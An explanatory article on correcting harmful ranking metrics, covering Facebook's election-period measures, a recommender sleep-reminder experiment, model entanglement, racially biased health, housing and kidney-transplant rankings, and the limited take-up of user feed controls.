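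Internal metrics for incitement had indeed returned to pre-election levels by early December. But the rollback was less orderly than Rosen suggests. Staff mistakenly switched off three measures early, including a freeze on comments in groups with a lot of hateful and violent speech. The company left them off because the mistake was "not likely to be obvious" and a correction wasn't "worth the risk". When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Facebook to keep its protections until Georgia's Senate runoff on 5 January, the company replied that a state election did not qualify.

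Growth was another reason. The limit on invitations mattered because 0.3% of the members of "Stop the Steal" groups, which claimed that the election was stolen, sent 30% of the invitations. In February 2021, two months after first lifting the limit, Facebook found that lower limits had reduced accepted invitations by 16% to 29%, new memberships by 3% to 5%, and daily active groups by 1% to 2%, but had no statistically significant effect on the outcomes staff cared about most.

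According to the same assessment, the limit stopped 400 people from sending more invitations to the first Stop the Steal group on 4 November, and 250 the next day. An average across all groups could easily fail to show this effect. If the most dangerous groups produced 1% of violent posts and a limit halved their output, the total would fall by only 0.5%. A company can measure the drawbacks of such a limit every day, while the benefit may come almost entirely from a few days in one year.

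But the limit was not enough by itself. With it in force, that first group gained more than 360,000 members in under 23 hours. Facebook removed the group, but 321 others appeared by the end of November, and the company acted against only 43. The memo attributes this more to fear of angering Republican politicians than to the pursuit of engagement. It is an unpublished draft by committee staff, but it draws on internal documents and interviews, and its explanation fits Facebook's reluctance to adopt a policy against false claims about the election result.

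One of Facebook's measures also failed while it was officially still in force. The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) reports that the company was still recommending political groups in January, after promising to stop. Staff began investigating the "leakage" on the day The Markup published its first story. In at least one earlier test, the classifier used to detect political content had missed up to 35% of it, and it struggled with groups less than two or three weeks old.

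These measures were also the basis of the objection to Facebook's experiment with chronological feeds. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. The experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, although the two studies defined such content differently. The fall lasted until March, but Facebook turned off the news-quality measure for over a month of that time, so the measure can't explain the whole fall. The experimenters stand by their results.

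### The sleep reminders that kept people up

A correction can also fail because the ranking system learns from it. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep.

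From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to receive a boost for these clips. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small amount to each clip's ranking score. The boost did not guarantee that a clip would appear, and it stopped for each user after one did. The other 90% kept the ordinary ranking. The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group who were active on the first day.

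About 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. These were the effects on everyone assigned to the boost, whether or not they received a clip:

| Measure | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Total time in the app | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear effect |
| Time between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% over the next eight weeks |
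| Time watching live streams | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The campaign was meant to get people to sleep, but Luo and colleagues estimate that the reminders increased time in the app at night by 93% that week among people who saw one because of the boost.

They explain this through the feedback loop. Suppose a system estimates a user's interest in celebrity clips by the share she has finished. It has shown her 20 and she finished one, so the estimate is 5%. Clips need 8% to enter her feed, so the system stops showing them and collects no more data on them. Then the campaign boosts a 21st clip, and she finishes it. The estimate rises to 2 in 21, or 9.5%, and celebrity clips now qualify without a boost. If she would finish 30% of them, later clips will push the estimate higher. The platform's actual model is far more complex, but this is how one forced recommendation can alter a feed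 after the campaign has ended.

The feeds changed over the following eight weeks. The share of recommendations rose by 3.9% for games, 2.5% for anime and 0.6% for celebrity entertainment, and fell by 1.3% for current affairs and 2.4% for books. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most. Users also became more likely to watch what the system recommended, but this increase did not follow the same pattern across categories. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the system had learned to match videos to people better, and that the clips had not simply advertised celebrities.

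The random assignment makes the rise in use convincing. The analysis treats each user's eight days as independent, which makes the margins of error too small, but both effects in the campaign week would remain clearly above zero even after the largest possible correction. The explanation is less certain. The researchers could not observe what the system believed about each user, and games gained far more than the celebrity videos that supposedly started the process. People who stayed up later may also have watched more of what people usually watch at that hour. The effect seemed largest among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as the theory predicts, but the differences between groups were within the margin of error.

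The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small change, which makes it especially valuable to repeat the experiment on another platform. Luo and colleagues say the campaign altered about 0.25% of daily recommendations, because users see roughly 400 videos a day and the boost could add only one, but that is an upper limit for a single day. Over eight days a user would see about 3,200 videos, and only about one user in six received a reminder because of the boost, so on average the campaign added about 0.005% of what the group saw.

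Control users may have experienced some of the effect, because the system trains on data from all users. The measured difference would then be smaller than the true effect. A/B tests on systems that learn generally have this problem, since a change for one group can slowly reach the other.

Anyone running a well-being campaign should therefore measure the behaviour it is meant to change, and keep measuring for weeks after it ends. A platform that counted only how many people received a reminder would have seen an eightfold increase and judged the campaign a success. Engineers could also leave reactions to campaign clips out of the training data, or put the reminder in a plain notice outside the ranked feed. The experiment didn't test either remedy, only friendly clips by famous people. It also didn't include a survey of how users felt, so it can't show whether the extra viewing was worth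 the lost sleep.

### Models that depend on one another

In the sleep experiment, one change affected dozens of kinds of video because they all compete for places in a feed that learns from the same behaviour. Engineers call this dependence "entanglement", and it also exists between models.

On Reels, a change to Meta's main ranking model can also change which videos are considered for ranking. Meta's interest model relies on the main model's predictions, and Meta uses the interest model's output as a label to train some of the models that choose those videos.

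Suppose the interest model predicts satisfaction as 0.2 plus twice the predicted chance of a like, and a video needs 0.55 for a boost. A video with a 0.20 predicted chance of a like scores 0.60 and qualifies. Engineers then correct the like model, which had overestimated likes, and the video's predicted chance falls to 0.15. Its predicted satisfaction falls to 0.50 and it loses the boost, although no viewer's opinion has changed. If the models that select videos then train on the lower score, they will select fewer similar videos. The team that corrected the like model may see only that its predictions are more accurate.

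Companies can limit this by retraining the dependent models before launch and testing them together. That makes each correction slower and more expensive. It also makes rollback harder, because restoring the old model for predicting likes would leave the dependent models trained to work with the new one.

### When one model produces the feed

Generative recommenders replace some of these separate parts with a large model that processes a person's past behaviour as a sequence, much as a language model processes text, and predicts what comes next. Some designs keep the value model. X, for example, now uses one large model to predict what a user will do but still combines the predictions with separate weights, so the company can change how much a reply counts without retraining the model.

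OneRec, which the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou introduced in 2025, goes further and generates the recommended videos directly. A reward model trained on users' behaviour scores possible recommendations, and further training teaches OneRec to favour those with high scores. Such a system has no comment weight, applied to forecasts when the feed is ranked, that engineers could cut from 15 to 2. They can instead change the reward, which may itself be a weighted sum, but the change affects users only after more training. That training adjusts the parameters behind every recommendation, so a correction for quarrelsome comments could also change which cookery videos people see.

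Demotion still works at the end of the process, because a classifier can remove a video from the list the model produces. But the model may keep producing similar videos until someone changes what it learns from. Combining many models into one removes mismatches like the one between the like model and the interest model, but it also leaves engineers fewer places to make small changes they can quickly reverse.

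## How have health care, housing and transplant rankings been corrected?

Hospitals and housing agencies also rank people by proxies, but they don't sell advertising, so advertising can't explain why they keep using a harmful proxy. In the United States, one such ranking chose patients for extra medical care, another helped decide which homeless people should get housing first, and a third affected how soon people with failing kidneys could receive a transplant. Researchers found that Black people fared worse under all three than their needs seemed to justify.

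The health care, housing and transplant rankings all lasted for years, so a bad proxy can persist in a system without advertisers. The transplant ranking has come closest to a full correction, because one national body could order every hospital to stop using the old formula and restore some of the waiting time patients had lost.

### Ranking patients by predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give extra help to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so software ranks patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial product that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

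Cost depends on how ill people are and how much care they get. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of treatment a year for patients who can easily see a doctor, and $1,500 for patients who can't. Someone with easy access and three illnesses costs $6,000, as does someone with poor access and four. A ranking based on predicted cost gives them the same score, although the second patient is sicker. If the programme admits everyone above $7,000, a patient with easy access needs four illnesses to qualify and a patient with poor access needs five. The forecasts in this example are perfectly accurate, so more data about costs would not help.

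Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. Only 17.7% of the patients whom the software selected for extra help were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%. (These are shares of the places in the programme, and people sometimes misread them as the share of Black patients who got help.)

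An ordinary check of the software would probably have missed the problem, because the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 article on how researchers choose what to measure, argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with separate evidence of illness.

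The researchers then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the number of Black patients in that group without adding places to the programme.

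The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new label reduced that gap by 84%.

There is much less public evidence about whether hospitals adopted the new label. Developing a fix with the company that sells the software is promising, but each health system decides which product and version to use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later analysis of the same problem, still says that such tools often predict future spending. The original findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out, so the bias may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

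A health system could identify the least biased label from a small sample of its patient records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, tested a method for comparing total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as labels. Its researchers concluded that the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough.

Total cost is a questionable label even for health systems that want the programme to save money, since a patient awaiting an unavoidable operation will be expensive however much extra help a nurse provides. A model that predicts avoidable costs would suit that aim better, and in the study such a model also selected more Black patients.

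### The questionnaire that ranked homeless people

There is less agreement about what a housing ranking should measure. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development requires communities that receive its homelessness funding to assess people in a standard way and prioritize the most vulnerable, according to the *CESTTRR Final Report* (2023), from a Los Angeles research project. The most common assessment tool was the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), which the consulting firm OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions created.

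Interviewers ask about subjects such as past homelessness, use of emergency services, mental health and daily functioning, and add points for signs of vulnerability. In the second version for single adults, scores run from 0 to 17, and a score of 8 or more suggests someone may need long-term supportive housing.

The Markup (2023) reported that Black people made up 30% of homeless people in Los Angeles County in 2022 but tended to receive lower scores. An information packet told staff in capital letters not to volunteer the score or explain the scoring, so people often had little chance to challenge the result. Racial disparities in the results were not limited to Los Angeles. The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022) counted at least three studies that found them.

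A lower average score doesn't prove bias, since one group could be less vulnerable on average, but the questions give good reason to suspect it. Suppose two people have the same untreated mental illness and need housing equally. One has often gone to emergency rooms and tells the interviewer so, and might score 9. The other avoids hospitals and says little to strangers, and might score 6. If Black people have less access to care or more reason to distrust an interviewer, their scores will be too low for much the same reason that their predicted medical costs were.

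Choosing a replacement for the score is harder. Vulnerability could mean the risk of dying on the street, of needing hospital care or of staying homeless, and each would produce a different ranking. The National Alliance to End Homelessness describes one study in which the youth version predicted who would return to homelessness, and another in which the adult version did not. Researchers also can't observe how someone who received housing would have fared on the street. A high scorer who does well after being housed may have been a poor choice, or may be doing well because of the housing.

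In *The Time Seems Right*, published in December 2020, OrgCode itself called for an end to the VI-SPDAT questionnaire, though "not right away". It wanted a new tool designed with racial equity in mind, and worried that misuse of the old one and arguments about it were distracting people from ending homelessness. It also complained that researchers had evaluated the tool without asking its creators what it was for. OrgCode stopped supporting the VI-SPDAT at the end of 2022 but kept a longer assessment, the full SPDAT, for planning people's care.

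Many communities continued to use the VI-SPDAT because they still needed a way to rank people. Federal rules required a standard assessment, and dropping the questionnaire would not create more housing. As the end of support approached, the Canadian Alliance to End Homelessness (CAEH) noted that nobody had released an equivalent set of tools covering single adults, families and young people.

Ownership also made small corrections difficult. The Metro Denver Homeless Initiative (MDHI) told its partners that researchers and others in the field agreed the tool was racially inequitable. MDHI couldn't change the questions because OrgCode owned them, so it trained the partners' interviewers to use the tool but ask the questions more sensitively. Better interviewing might reduce the disparity, but it can't change how many points each answer is worth.

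Communities have therefore replaced the VI-SPDAT questionnaire at very different speeds. Part of Oregon developed its own tool in 2022, and Portland State University's homelessness research centre, HRAC, later analysed whether it was fairer. In Los Angeles, a committee on homelessness among Black people called for research on the VI-SPDAT in December 2018, according to *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science*. More than four years later, the city's homelessness agency acknowledged "troubling racial disparities" and said it was working with two universities on a new assessment.

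The Ohio Balance of State Continuum of Care's *Common Assessment Tool Transition Announcement* (May 2025) introduced HARP, a replacement for the VI-SPDAT, for many of the state's smaller communities nearly four and a half years after OrgCode had asked people to phase out the older tool. The delay is understandable, since a hurried replacement might have had the same faults, but people who needed housing were going through the old assessment in the meantime.

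### Race in the kidney formula

Kidney function is hard to measure directly, so doctors estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A lower estimate, or eGFR, means worse function. From 1999, a standard formula raised the eGFR of Black patients by 21%, partly on the mistaken theory that Black people have more muscle and therefore produce more creatinine. A later formula raised it by 16%.

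David Jones, a Harvard professor who studies the culture of medicine, said in The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) that supporters of the adjustment had seen it as progressive, a way to personalise medicine. It was not meant to harm Black patients, but nobody had checked carefully enough how such formulas worked in practice.

Small differences in eGFR mattered because patients who are not on dialysis can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR is 20 or lower. Suppose a Black patient's eGFR is 18 without the adjustment. The 16% adjustment raises it to 20.9, which is too high to qualify. Her unadjusted eGFR would have to fall to 17.2 before her adjusted eGFR reached 20. If she loses two points a year, she qualifies about 1.4 years later than a white patient with the same kidney function. With the older 21% adjustment, the delay would be about 1.7 years. She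 could also accumulate time by starting dialysis, but doctors try to arrange a transplant before a patient needs dialysis.

In 2020 two national kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider the race-based formula. Some specialists thought removing race would be an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought a yes-or-no question about race was poor science. In 2021 the task force recommended a formula without race. From 27 July 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for allocating organs, prohibited hospitals from using the race-based formula for OPTN purposes.

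The new formula made little visible difference at first. Hospitals added 6,605 Black candidates to the waiting list in the six months before the rule and 6,629 in the six months after, and transplants did not change much either, according to HRSA's *Six-month monitoring report for OPTN race-neutral eGFR calculations requirement now available*. This comparison probably understates the benefit, because some hospitals had already switched formulas. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, for example, stopped using the race-based formula in November 2021. The new formula alone also did nothing for people who had already joined the list too late.

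### Giving back lost waiting time

OPTN therefore also ordered hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates already on their lists. From 5 January 2023, hospitals had a year to review their lists, tell patients about the policy and apply for extra waiting time for every eligible Black candidate. For each application, the hospital had to find an old laboratory result that was above 20 with the race adjustment and would have been 20 or lower without it. OPTN then moved the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that result.

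By June 2025, 21,119 people had received credit for additional waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years. ConsultantLive gives the total as 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 years each. A few patients gained more than 20 years. These corrections are large, given that people usually wait three to five years for a kidney.

Researchers compared transplants before and after the order, using data on 181,314 candidates from January 2022 to June 2025. *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test*, a 2026 Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the change and then levelled off. During the study, 7,484 of the people who had gained time received a kidney. Many of them would have received one eventually without the extra time, so this figure does not measure how many transplants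 the policy caused.

The transplant rate for non-Black patients did not change significantly. Some doctors took this as evidence that helping Black patients had not harmed others, but Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, cautioned that more kidneys had become available in those years (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*).

His caution matters because, with a fixed supply, a kidney that goes to one person can't go to another. The study included 56,344 Black candidates, so an increase of 5.3 per 1,000 would be about 300 transplants. If those transplants had all come from the other 124,970 candidates, the rate for that group would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000. A growing supply could easily hide a fall of that size. The policy would still be fair in that case, because the people who lost places would have owed them partly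 to the faulty formula.

### The patients whom the correction missed

Estimates of how many Black candidates gained waiting time vary, presumably because researchers count candidates and listings differently. Oza gives 27%, CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year, and the totals in the national study imply about 37%. Some of the candidates who gained no time had never lost any, but many had no way to prove that they had lost time.

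Northwestern's records show what went wrong. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, followed 274 Black patients there whom the national system had identified as candidates for extra time:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained time | 109 |
| Lacked the necessary laboratory results | 104 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
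| Had left the waiting list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Patients often have blood tests at several clinics whose records the transplant hospital can't see. Some clinics have also reportedly erased old results that used the race-based formula, which destroyed the evidence patients needed. Obayemi and colleagues suggest giving patients a guide who helps them request old records. Other hospitals obtained extra time for 26% to 54% of the patients they reviewed, and this variation may partly reflect how hard the staff searched.

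People who first learned of their kidney disease when they needed emergency dialysis were even less likely to benefit from the correction, because they may have had no earlier test. The correction therefore mostly helped patients who had already been seeing doctors regularly, and it did not help anyone who died before reaching the list. The care-management score had a similar fault, since it also underestimated the needs of people who got less care.

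OPTN tightened the rules with *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), which took effect on 10 September 2025. Every kidney programme must now write down which records it will search and tell all candidates whether they are eligible. Programmes had until 11 September 2026 to inform people who had joined the list since January 2024.

Transplant hospitals were the only group whose members opposed the proposal in public comments. Opponents said that contacting past candidates would divert staff from other work, according to Poff's (2025) briefing for OPTN's board. The OPTN committee that drafted the proposal kept the requirement because it thought patients' understanding of the policy mattered more than the extra work for hospitals. OPTN expected to spend about $124,000 on its own part of the 2025 change but predicted a "medium-high" financial impact on hospitals.

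The correction also depends on keeping records of race, even though the new formula doesn't use it. Hospitals need these records to identify the patients the old adjustment affected, and researchers need them to see whether the gap in transplants is closing. Lapid reported for Reuters in March 2026 that the study's researchers were worried about efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity data in the national kidney disease database.

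### What made correction easier or harder

The three rankings differ in ways that help to explain how far each correction went:

| | Care-management score | Housing questionnaire | Kidney formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the metric | The developer and each health system | OrgCode owned the questions, but each community chose its tool | OPTN sets rules for all transplant hospitals |
| Is there a better target? | Yes, direct measures of illness | People disagree about what to measure | Yes, an estimate without the race adjustment |
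| Who bears the cost of change | Health systems that must test and install a new model | Communities that must design a tool and retrain staff | Mainly transplant hospitals, through staff time |
| Can past harm be repaired? | Partly, by offering places to patients the software missed | Rarely, because the old answers may be misleading | Partly, by restoring waiting time to those with records |

Central control seems to have made the biggest difference. OPTN banned the race-based formula within about a year of the task force's recommendation, while some communities took more than four years to replace a questionnaire that its own developer wanted to retire. OPTN's authority wasn't the only reason it moved faster, since it also had a ready-made replacement, which the housing agencies lacked. Central control also doesn't guarantee an early correction. Race had been in the standard kidney formula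 for more than two decades, and a mistake in a national standard affects every hospital that follows it.

Like OPTN, a social media company can change the ranking for all its users at once. Divided control, which may explain why a housing questionnaire stayed in use for so long, can't explain why Facebook kept a weight it could have changed in a day. Advertising gives social media companies a financial reason to hesitate, whereas nobody in the transplant system earned more because Black patients waited longer.

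Choosing a target is difficult for both kinds of ranking. Even without ads, Facebook would have to decide what makes a post worthwhile, just as housing agencies have to decide what makes someone vulnerable. The choice was easier in health care because researchers could count chronic illnesses without first agreeing on what a good life is.

OPTN was able to repair some of the harm from the kidney formula by adding the missing days, because a waiting list records each person's place in days. A health system could similarly apply a better label to its records from the past few years and invite the patients whom the old software had missed, but it could not give them the care they should already have received. Housing agencies' records are less useful for this. If someone concealed an illness from an interviewer in 2019, no new scoring rule can recover it from the old answers, so the agency would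 have to find that person and ask again.

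## Do user controls correct the metric?

The new kidney formula applied to every patient on the waiting list, whether or not they knew about eGFR. Social media companies, by contrast, often respond to complaints about ranking by leaving the default feed unchanged and offering users a setting. Users who dislike what engagement ranking selects may be able to switch to a newest-first feed, mark posts "not interested", choose topics, or install outside software that reorders posts.

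Some of these controls work well for people who use them persistently. But most of them have very few users, so nearly everyone still gets the default ranking, and publishers still have the same reasons to write for it.

Controls do avoid the main objection to quality ratings, that somebody has to decide what is good. One person can keep the political arguments she enjoys while her neighbour turns them off. A bad choice also affects only the person who made it, and they can usually undo it.

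### Feeds without personalised ranking

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not depend on profiling the user. On Facebook and Instagram, this feed is chronological. It is the most thorough user control because it removes the value model for anyone who chooses it, but the people posting still write for the ranked feed.

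About a quarter of the people in the 2023 experiment on X were already using its chronological feed, but the share among all users may be quite different because the participants were active users who were paid to take part.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* (2026) notes that the EU's optional feed has produced no measurable evidence of greater satisfaction or wellbeing among young people. This is weak evidence that the feed doesn't help those who choose it, because a survey of all teenagers could easily miss a benefit to the few who switch. The 2020 election experiments are more informative because they moved people to a chronological feed at random, and they found no detectable change in political attitudes. A chronological feed is worth offering to people who want one, but there is little reason to expect it to fix much of the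 harm.

### "Not interested" buttons

Pressing "not interested" should make the system show that person fewer similar posts. Each press also becomes a training label, so it can affect what other people see. At X's December 2026 weights, a 0.1% predicted chance of a press lowers a post's score by 0.056 points, more than the 0.035 points added by a 5% predicted chance of a like. A rarely used button can therefore influence many feeds, although the predictions depend on the tastes of the few people who press it.

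Two studies of YouTube's buttons in 2022 produced very different results. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used bots. Each bot watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or the American political right, and then used one control over and over to try to get rid of the topic. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes an experiment with real people, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The extension randomly assigned each person to a group, which determined what the button told YouTube. In the control group, it sent nothing. Engadget reported the results for each type of feedback:

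| Control | Bots: fall in the topic's share of the homepage | People: unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 88% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | 77% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 49% | 43% |
| Dislike | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for recommended ones | 12% |

The studies measured different things. The bots pressed "not interested" whenever the topic appeared on the homepage, and Liu and colleagues counted how much of the topic remained. Mozilla's volunteers rejected all sorts of videos and otherwise used YouTube as usual, perhaps watching similar videos the next day. Mozilla then checked whether later recommendations resembled the rejected ones. The bot study is therefore better evidence of what the button can do than of what people get from it, which Mozilla's study shows better.

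Both studies found that the controls worked less well on recommendations shown beside a playing video. When bots used the controls, they had no significant effect on those recommendations. This is presumably because the current video is a strong clue to what someone will watch next.

"Not interested" was YouTube's most effective button in the bot study, but 44% of the American adult YouTube users surveyed by Liu and colleagues did not know it existed. Of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it.

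### When people watch what they rejected

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), Kaplan, Patel and colleagues ran a similar test on TikTok's mobile app. They trained accounts to receive cooking videos, then copied the viewing history into new accounts that behaved differently. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that marked it "not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share for an account with no interest in cooking.

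The researchers then ran 15 trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button reduced the topic more than skipping did in 10 of them. Next, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. The topic returned in 11 of the 15 trials for accounts that had only skipped it, and in 5 for accounts that had pressed the button.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the person started watching again. Someone who has rediscovered cooking will be glad to see the recipes return, but someone who pressed "not interested" on betting videos to help himself stop gambling, and then lingered on one late at night, won't want more of them. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, it was probably his reflective self that pressed the button and his impulsive self that lingered. A system that gives more weight to the recent viewing will follow the impulsive self's preference and show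 him more betting videos.

Bots are more persistent than people, and these bots did not comment, follow anyone or develop new interests. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that audits of the app are hard to reproduce and that their findings don't stay valid for long, so the exact percentages may already be out of date.

On TikTok, users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find the button. Even fewer people seem to use Instagram's version. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a Knight-Georgetown Institute report on documents from American lawsuits, cites a Meta figure of 0.029% of users between November 2023 and April 2024, or about one in 3,400. This is so low that it may count only the version of the feature that Instagram launched in January 2023.

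### Choosing topics

Companies have recently added more ways for people to say what they want. TikTok's "Manage Topics" tool lets people see more or less of broad subjects, and its filters block keywords they choose. In December 2025, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which lets people see and edit the interests it has inferred from their use of Reels. Threads users can change their feed for three days by posting a request that begins "Dear Algo". YouTube has tested a feed that people adjust by typing a description.

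There is little public evidence about how many people use these tools. TikTok told European regulators that 2,619,937 people in the EU were filtering keywords or hashtags as of March 2025. If TikTok had around 150 million users in the EU, fewer than 2% were using the filters. Chapman and Steinberg object that TikTok's count doesn't show whether the filters work.

A topic setting may also leave the original problem in place, because the system can still choose posts within each topic by predicted engagement. Suppose a feed of 50 posts includes 20 about politics, and the 8 angriest of these have the highest scores. The user asks for less politics, and the system keeps only the 10 political posts with the highest scores. She loses 10 calm posts and still sees all 8 angry ones. A setting for tone, or a ranking based on which individual posts she says she wants, would serve her better. When Milli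 and colleagues tried ranking by stated preference on Twitter, the feed showed less anger, but mostly because it included fewer posts from the other political side.

### Outside software

A browser extension can reorder a feed by any rule its user chooses, without the company's agreement. When Piccardi and colleagues used one to move hostile posts lower in people's X feeds, those people came to feel slightly warmer towards the opposing political party.

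However, an extension of this kind mostly rearranges what the platform has already sent. It also usually works only in a browser on a computer, but about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices. To copy viewing histories between accounts, Kaplan and colleagues had to work out how TikTok's app compresses its data and signs its messages to the company's servers. Few ordinary users could do that, and an app update could break whatever they built.

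Outside software can also make existing controls easier to use. Giving YouTube feedback on a recommendation takes at least two clicks, which Mozilla's button reduced to one. People with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people without it. The difference was statistically significant only when Mozilla excluded people who had given feedback more than 50 times. This exclusion can bias the comparison, but the ratio was about the same without it. The button had no significant effect on how much people watched, so YouTube could probably offer something similar without losing views.

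Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* reports 22,722 volunteers. That is a very large sample but a tiny fraction of YouTube's audience, and the volunteers were probably unusually unhappy with their recommendations.

### Users who coordinate

Users sometimes try to change what the system recommends to other people. On TikTok, some readers engage with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses them. For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. They then used game theory to work out when such a campaign could succeed.

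The model starts with a table of ratings, with a row per user and a column per item. A majority and a minority like entirely different items. The system can't learn everyone's tastes, so it keeps only the patterns in the table whose singular value, a standard measure of strength from linear algebra, reaches a threshold. It then recommends one item to each person. If the minority's tastes fall below the threshold, the system recommends them popular items they don't want.

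Suppose 25 popular books each have 40 readers who rate that book 5 and rate nothing else. Each book's pattern has a strength of √(40 × 5²), or about 32. Four other readers rate only one obscure book, also giving it a 5, so its pattern has a strength of √(4 × 5²) = 10. If the system keeps only patterns with a strength above 20, it does not capture what those four readers like.

Now two fans of each popular book, 50 people in total, agree to give the obscure book a rating of 4. This makes its rating pattern strong enough for the system to keep. The four readers get the book they want, and the 50 fans still get their own favourites because they rated those higher.

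The main theorem says that this works whenever the campaigners rate the niche item below every majority user's favourite and the following condition holds:

t² < min(M², cη² + s) − ηA√n

Here t is the threshold, M is the strength of the weakest majority pattern, c is the number of campaigners and η is the rating they agree on. The sum of the squared genuine ratings of the niche item is s, the number of popular items is n, and A is the highest total rating that the campaigners give to any one popular item. In the example, the left side is 400 and the right side is 900 − 200 = 700, so the campaign succeeds. The last term is there because the niche item is harder for the system to separate from a popular one if the campaigners all like the same popular item.

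A platform that maximises engagement gains from the protest. In the model, engagement is the sum of all ratings, and the campaign adds 50 × 4 = 200 to a total of 5,020, an increase of about 4%. On a real platform, those ratings would be extra views, likes and comments, which give the company more chances to show ads. Fedorova and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows directly from their assumptions. The platform would gain less if campaigners had limited time and neglected other posts to support the chosen one.

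The campaign corrects the system's estimate of what a few people like, but it doesn't change the goal of maximising engagement. People who object to that goal can't use this method to oppose it, because it works by giving the platform more engagement. Bots and organised groups could also use the method to promote harmful material instead of an obscure book.

The researchers also tested the idea by training a language model on Goodreads data to recommend books. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, with little loss of overall accuracy. But the simulated campaign included 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books, far more than a real campaign is likely to recruit.

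### Low take-up and the power of defaults

Most of the evidence on how many people use optional settings concerns screen time and parental supervision rather than ranking. Chapman and Steinberg collected figures for TikTok and Meta, and the same researchers add one for Snap in *Measuring Risk II* (2026):

| Tool | On by default? | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok daily screen-time reminder | Yes | 77–91% of users |
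| TikTok screen-time breaks | No | About 1.5% of users |
| TikTok sleep reminders | No | 0.7–1.8% of users |
| Instagram "Take a Break" | No | 0.4% of teenagers |
| Instagram parental supervision | No | 0.38% of US teenagers |
| Snap Family Center | No | Under 0.33% of teenagers |

These numbers come from the plaintiffs' filings and expert reports, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their side. Still, only a very large error would explain the gap between 1.5% and 77%.

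Many people probably ignore these tools because they are happy with the apps as they are, but others may not know about them or may find them hard to use. In TikTok's own research, between 20% and 59% of users wanted more screen-time tools, while only 37% knew about the existing ones. One expert counted seven steps to change the settings.

The companies expected the low take-up. Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use "Take a Break". Snap's initial goal for Family Center was "a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to", which didn't depend much on whether families used it.

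The high figure for TikTok's reminder mostly reflects people who never turned it off, so it doesn't show that they wanted it or that it helped. For the same reason, most people staying on a ranked feed is weak evidence that they prefer it.

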